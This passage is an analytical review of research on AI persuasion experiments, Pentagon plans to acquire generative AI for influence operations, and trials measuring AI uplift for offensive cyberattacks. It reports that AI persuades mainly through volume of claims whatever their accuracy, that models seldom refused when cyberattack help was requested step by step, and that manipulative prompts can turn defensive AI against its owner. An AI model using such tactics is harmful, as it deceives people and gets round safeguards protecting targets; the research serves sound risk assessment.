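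There are now much better experiments on opinion change than Helmus had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI raised charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

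The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little by making things up, at least in conversations like these.

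When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, and that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

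These results are consistent with the small effects of fake video that Helmus reported, but they suggest that he and his sources focused on the wrong kind of AI output. In the primer, he considered AI text mainly as a way to mass-produce posts and articles. A conversation in which an AI makes many claims, true or false, now looks more persuasive than a fake video.

Reach still matters, because the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were paid to take part. If a campaign could get 1% of a country's voters into such a conversation, and each of them moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. That could matter in the last days of a very close election, or if people talked to the same system every week. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness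 does, so it may matter more for mass persuasion. They also cite reports that covert operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations, but nobody has published a measurement of how those conversations affected public opinion. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that good policy is extremely hard to develop without such measurements.

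### Advice on AI for US military influence

RAND has also advised the Pentagon on using the same technology. *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (Marcellino, Welch and colleagues, 2025) examines how the department buys generative AI for attempts to affect what foreign audiences think, feel or do. The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate sponsored the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025).

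The researchers interviewed 18 experts from the department, companies and government research organizations, and held a workshop with 24 people from the department's influence units. Participants wanted to produce more material with fewer people, translate quickly, and test messages on a chatbot that simulated the target audience. Some wanted to clone voices, for example to get enemy troops to surrender by imitating their commander.

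Marcellino and colleagues concluded that the department needed generative AI for this work but had invested too little and had no overall plan. Their main recommendations, as set out in Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*, were to:

- have the Pentagon's senior adviser on information operations direct closer coordination among the units that do influence work;
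- define formally what those units need, and buy or reassess tools more often;
- match the purchasing method to the tool, from systems for the whole department to software that one unit builds for itself;
- train staff, and write guidelines on the use of AI output.

A workshop like this is a sensible way to learn what users want and what makes it hard to buy. Practitioners know, for instance, whether purchasing staff understand their requests. They are less reliable on whether their own field lacks investment, and their wanting a tool is not evidence that it would change a foreign audience's mind. The workshop also could not show whether a lack of content had held US campaigns back. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of fake accounts that US Central Command had run on Twitter and Facebook, and it had failed to attract much of an audience, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*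 (2025). It is not clear that faster writing would have helped, but better analysis of audiences might have, and RAND's summary puts analysis, planning and assessment ahead of content in its main finding.

An obvious objection is that RAND warns about AI manipulation while helping the Pentagon acquire it. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) is a RAND researcher's briefing to a congressional commission on the Chinese military's interest in manipulating social media. A year later, a RAND summary described Russian and Chinese disinformation campaigns, then listed the ability "to mount such campaigns where appropriate" among the reasons the US military needs generative AI.

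Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar criticism of US Special Operations Command's plans for AI that could "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", so a tool for countering propaganda would let the military do what its adversaries do. In response to this general concern, William Marcellino, the 2025 report's lead author, said that China and Russia already run such campaigns at scale and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

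His reply answers the charge of inconsistency. An analyst can think a foreign campaign harmful and still advise the government on how to respond, and influence activities include truthful messages as well as deception. But he offers no evidence that AI messaging effectively counters AI messaging, as opposed to exposing the fake accounts or warning the outlets that print their stories. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". The Hackenburg experiments give reason to doubt that this is generally true, though they tested open conversation rather than military propaganda.

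The target of deception also matters, because deceiving civilians can do lasting damage, while deceiving enemy soldiers about the time of a raid is an old practice of war. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Defense Department had secretly run a social media campaign in Asia to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine that the World Health Organization considered safe and effective.

US law and Pentagon policy generally bar the military from aiming propaganda at Americans. According to RAND's summary, the senior adviser on information operations, a post created by statute, must manage the risk that Americans will see material meant for foreigners. The full report, as quoted by The Sociable, acknowledges that this is increasingly difficult online. It also warns that AI could make a bad decision more damaging, including to civilians and to US credibility.

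The proposed safeguards are less developed than the plans for buying. Marcellino and colleagues asked officials to write guidelines for AI output, but RAND's summary doesn't make the guidelines a condition of buying. According to the summary, some of the faster contracting methods can also reduce transparency. RAND's *Planning Ethical Influence Operations* (2023) had proposed a more demanding procedure, under which planners would assess the ethical risk of each operation and write a justification that reviewers could challenge. The report argued that this was needed because the department had no framework for considering the ethics of influence outside legal review.

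## An experiment and expert judgment on AI-assisted cyberattacks

RAND published its recent reports on AI and cyberattacks between November 2025 and July 2026, more than four years after the center's last known report. The RAND unit behind each one is unconfirmed, and nothing public shows that the center produced any of them. The only visible link to the center is Quentin Hodgson, who did cyber work there before leading the 2025 report. The customer for the main experiment was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

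### A randomized trial of uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI model than without it. Testing the model alone does not measure uplift, because people may ask poor questions, misread good answers or already know what the model tells them.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of uplift, run between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools, and the control group did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

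The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people try to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers built three attack chains, each a series of questions that made up a complete operation. They compared how many participants finished, how far each got and how long each took, and separated novices from those with technical skills.

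Most of the estimated effects of AI access on completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were also insignificant.

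AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI mainly gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every stage. This could matter outside the laboratory if many would-be attackers now give up at the start.

The models' safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. That is roughly 16 people, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a model without safeguards, so the figures indicate inconvenience but don't measure how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

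### How much the trial could detect

A statistically insignificant result in a trial this small is weak evidence that AI did not help. Suppose novices were half of the sample, all of them tried the easiest chain and about half finished it. With 39 people in each group, an uplift of 18 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would have a margin of error of about 31 points. A trial would need around 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points.

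The harder chains were also uninformative because nearly everyone failed them, and a completion rate does not distinguish a person who almost succeeded from one who never got started. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a separate 2026 study, counted completed steps instead. Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios, and those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The effect was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71 steps), even though the trial was smaller than RAND's. Models rarely refused when users asked for help one step at a time, which suggests that the refusals in RAND's trial would be less of an obstacle to a patient attacker.

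The speed results are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed even though AI had helped them. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the finishers within them.

RAND's results hint at "skill-leveling", where AI helps the least skilled most, but data from a commercial hacking competition point the other way. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, and found large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Neither dataset settles who gains more. The competition teams were not randomly assigned, so the ones that chose agents may have differed in other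 ways. RAND's participants also used chatbots rather than agents, which can run commands themselves and may need an experienced person to notice when they go wrong.

### The same challenges with newer agents

In a RAND follow-up to the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs on a computer. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges with eight hours and a chatbot. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts to Claude Code and intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had hung.

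The follow-up had no novices and no control group, so it was not a second uplift trial. But almost nobody had solved the harder challenges unaided, and the agent can solve them for anyone able to install it, which implies close to the maximum possible uplift on those tasks. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That conclusion is a better guide to current risk than the insignificant results from the 2025 chatbots.

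One model used progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security warning, because an agent could similarly exploit a system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. It also means that testers have to reset a target completely between runs if they want to compare models.

Even the April models are no longer a good upper limit. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in long-standing, essential software. That is harder than breaking into a practice machine with deliberately planted flaws.

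However, no one was defending the practice machines. In the terms of the center's 2021 report, solving the challenges shows high performance, but effectiveness also depends on whether someone notices and stops the intrusion. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests would cost much more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### Recommendations from the trial

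Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to avoid enabling new attackers while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities. Corporate security teams should keep patching known flaws and prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help. For researchers, the advice is to:

- concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks;
- agree on standard uplift benchmarks and build tools to collect the data;
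- make studies of people working with AI a normal part of assessing a model's cyber capabilities.

They also want security analysts and AI companies to build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. They say policymakers should require developers to report how much their models could help attackers.

The last proposal needs more detail to be useful. A developer could run a small trial and truthfully report that it found no significant effect, even if its model were quite dangerous. A reporting rule should require developers to state the range of effects that the trial could not exclude, and to test again when the model or the tools around it change.

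*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who do this kind of research and documents some practical remedies, including standard task libraries and testing systems with tracked versions. These would let researchers repeat a trial quickly with a new model. Speed matters because RAND published its trial in May 2026, a month after the agents in its follow-up had made the main result out of date.

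### A framework for deciding what to do

Governments have to make decisions before such measurements are complete. Hodgson and colleagues ask how policymakers should prepare for AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks without knowing exactly what it will be able to do or when. They provide guiding questions on seven areas of government action: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

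In a hypothetical case, an AI company tells the US government that its unreleased model broke into copies of a widely used water-treatment control system with no human help. A week later, an intelligence report suggests that a criminal group abroad has a similar model. The questions below illustrate how officials could work through the seven areas and are not Hodgson and colleagues' wording.

| Area | Question | Decision that depends on the answer |
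|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Does the group really have the capability, and does it plan to use it? | Whether to prepare for a future threat or an imminent attack |
| Private sector | Can the control system's maker fix the flaw before the AI company releases its model? | Whether to ask for a delay or for early access for defenders |
| Law enforcement | Can police identify the group's members or seize its servers? | Whether to act now or keep watching |
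| Finance | Does the group rely on payments that the government can block? | Whether sanctions would hurt it |
| Commerce | Does it rent computing power from American firms? | Whether to tighten checks on customers |
| Diplomacy | Which allies use the same control system, and does any state protect the group? | Whom to warn and whom to pressure |
| Military | Could cyber forces disrupt the group without wider damage? | Whether to prepare an operation |

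Officials would first need at least a provisional answer to the intelligence question, because several of the other options make sense only if the group exists and has the model. They would also want to know what the company's test involved. If nobody was defending the copied systems, the test shows that the flaw can be exploited, but a utility that monitors its network might still stop the attack.

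Some of the options conflict. Warning thousands of water utilities would help them protect themselves, but the warning could also reach the criminals, who might attack sooner. Seizing servers could end an investigation that was about to identify the group's suppliers. A list of questions can reveal these conflicts, but officials still have to judge how much evidence justifies each step.

Hodgson and colleagues recommend that the government continue wargaming such scenarios, recruit more AI experts and get more access to AI, make critical infrastructure more resilient, and integrate AI responsibly into cyber defenses. In the water case, a wargame could expose the conflict between warning utilities and watching the group. Government experts with access to the model could check the company's account for themselves. Resilience is the easiest of the four to justify under uncertainty, because a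 utility that can run its pumps by hand is safer even if the warning was wrong or came too late.

The word "responsibly" in the fourth recommendation matters because attackers can target defensive AI itself. CSIS describes attacks that feed a defensive system manipulative prompts, sometimes turning it against its owner, and attacks that corrupt the data it relies on.

RAND Europe has since run exercises of this kind with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The exercises can show how officials might respond and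 where they would get stuck, but not how likely the crisis is, because the designers decide what the AI can do.

### Sulmeyer's argument about strategic attacks

Neither the trial nor the framework says how much damage AI-assisted attacks could do to a country. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve strategically. The argument has four steps:

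1. Governments and theorists have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but in practice attackers have almost always used them for tactical purposes. The operations rarely had broad, sustained effects.
2. Three constraints explain this. Attackers could not predict the effects of an operation with confidence, had to overcome complex classification structures, and struggled to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.
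3. The shortage of experts has limited strategic results the most.
4. AI will change all three constraints, but unequally. It will do most to relieve the shortage of experts, especially when it takes the form of agents that pursue goals with some autonomy.

The first step relies on publicly known operations. This is reasonable because an attack with broad and lasting effects would be hard to hide, but its cause might stay hidden. A country could suffer a long series of power grid failures without the public learning that an attacker was responsible.

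The second step leaves room for a different explanation. States may have been able to do more damage but chosen not to, because they feared retaliation or wanted to keep their access to an enemy's networks for use in a war. If restraint was the main reason the damage was limited, extra capacity would change less than Sulmeyer expects, at least in peacetime.

The conclusion depends most on the third step. If an attack needs experts, predictable effects and permission to share secrets, then removing the shortage of experts helps only until one of the other two becomes the limit. A military with a thousand capable AI agents might still hesitate to attack a power grid if it could not tell whether the blackout would last an hour or a month, or spread to an ally. Agents could rehearse an attack on a copy of the target, but the copy would not include all the connections and human reactions that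 make real effects hard to predict. Rules about who may know a secret also still apply when software does the work.

Attempting many intrusions could partly make up for unpredictability. An attacker that can try 500 intrusions may not care which ones succeed. This works better for someone who wants general disruption than for a commander who needs one radar to fail at a particular time. Criminals, who also have no classification system to deal with, may therefore benefit sooner than militaries.

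RAND's experiments offer some support for the fourth step. In 2025, people without expert skills mostly failed at the harder tasks even with AI, which is consistent with expertise being a constraint. By April 2026, agents could do those tasks cheaply. But the tasks fell far short of a national campaign against defended targets, so the evidence supports the direction of Sulmeyer's argument much better than the size of the effect.

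### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Sulmeyer focuses mainly on what attackers can do. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine four military competitions that AI might change: attackers against defenders, quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralized against decentralized command. They describe their assessment as preliminary and conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass, deception, mission command (which lets subordinates decide how to carry out an order) and cyber resilience.

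The emphasis on resilience suggests a more favorable outlook for defense than Sulmeyer's paper does, but a military needs resilience whichever side AI helps more. If attackers break in more often, being able to keep operating after a breach matters more. Both reports can also be right, since AI could make strategic attacks more feasible while giving well-prepared defenders an even larger advantage.

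Some of the disagreement among other analysts may come from the time periods they consider. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. CSIS similarly warns of a transition period in which attackers could move faster than defenders can under their existing procedures. An attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available, while a defender may have to test a patch and install it on thousands of machines without interrupting service.

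Some evidence suggests that defenders can benefit too. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that British government teams used AI to examine public government code and produced 407 security findings. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker bypass a login or run programs remotely. However, finding flaws improves security only if they are then fixed, and CSIS says that the best results from AI-enabled defense still come from controlled or pilot settings.

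*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. It collected nine existing arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, considered how AI might change each, and found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. That seems right for cyber conflict as a whole, but narrower questions may still have clear answers, such as whether a hospital with a small security staff is safer than it was a year ago.

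### Tests that could settle the disagreement

A trial that gave AI to attackers, defenders, both or neither would measure the balance directly. For example, attackers might reach their goal in 20% of attempts when neither side has AI, 60% when only they have it, 10% when only the defenders do, and 25% when both do. A test that gave AI only to attackers would show an uplift of 40 points, but attackers' success rate would rise by only 5 points once both sides had adopted AI. RAND's challenges had no defenders, so they could not measure either number.

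Such a trial would need many defending teams, because one exceptionally good or bad team could decide the result. It should also vary how quickly defenders can install patches, since the argument that there will be a dangerous transition period depends on patching being slow. If attackers gained a lot against slow defenders and little against fast ones, governments would have a strong reason to fund faster patching.

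Testing Sulmeyer's argument would require different measurements. Before each attack, the attackers could record which services they expected to disrupt and for how long, and researchers could compare these forecasts with what happened. Researchers could also count how many operations one expert can supervise at once. If AI greatly increased that number but the forecasts remained just as poor, it would have removed the shortage of experts without making the effects of attacks predictable. The case for strategic attacks would then depend on whether a large number of attacks is enough.

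No laboratory test can show whether states are holding back by choice, but the misuse database that Aguirre and colleagues propose could help show whether attacks become more frequent or more damaging after new models come out. It would need to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a rise in damage could come from more attackers, better attackers or worse defenses.
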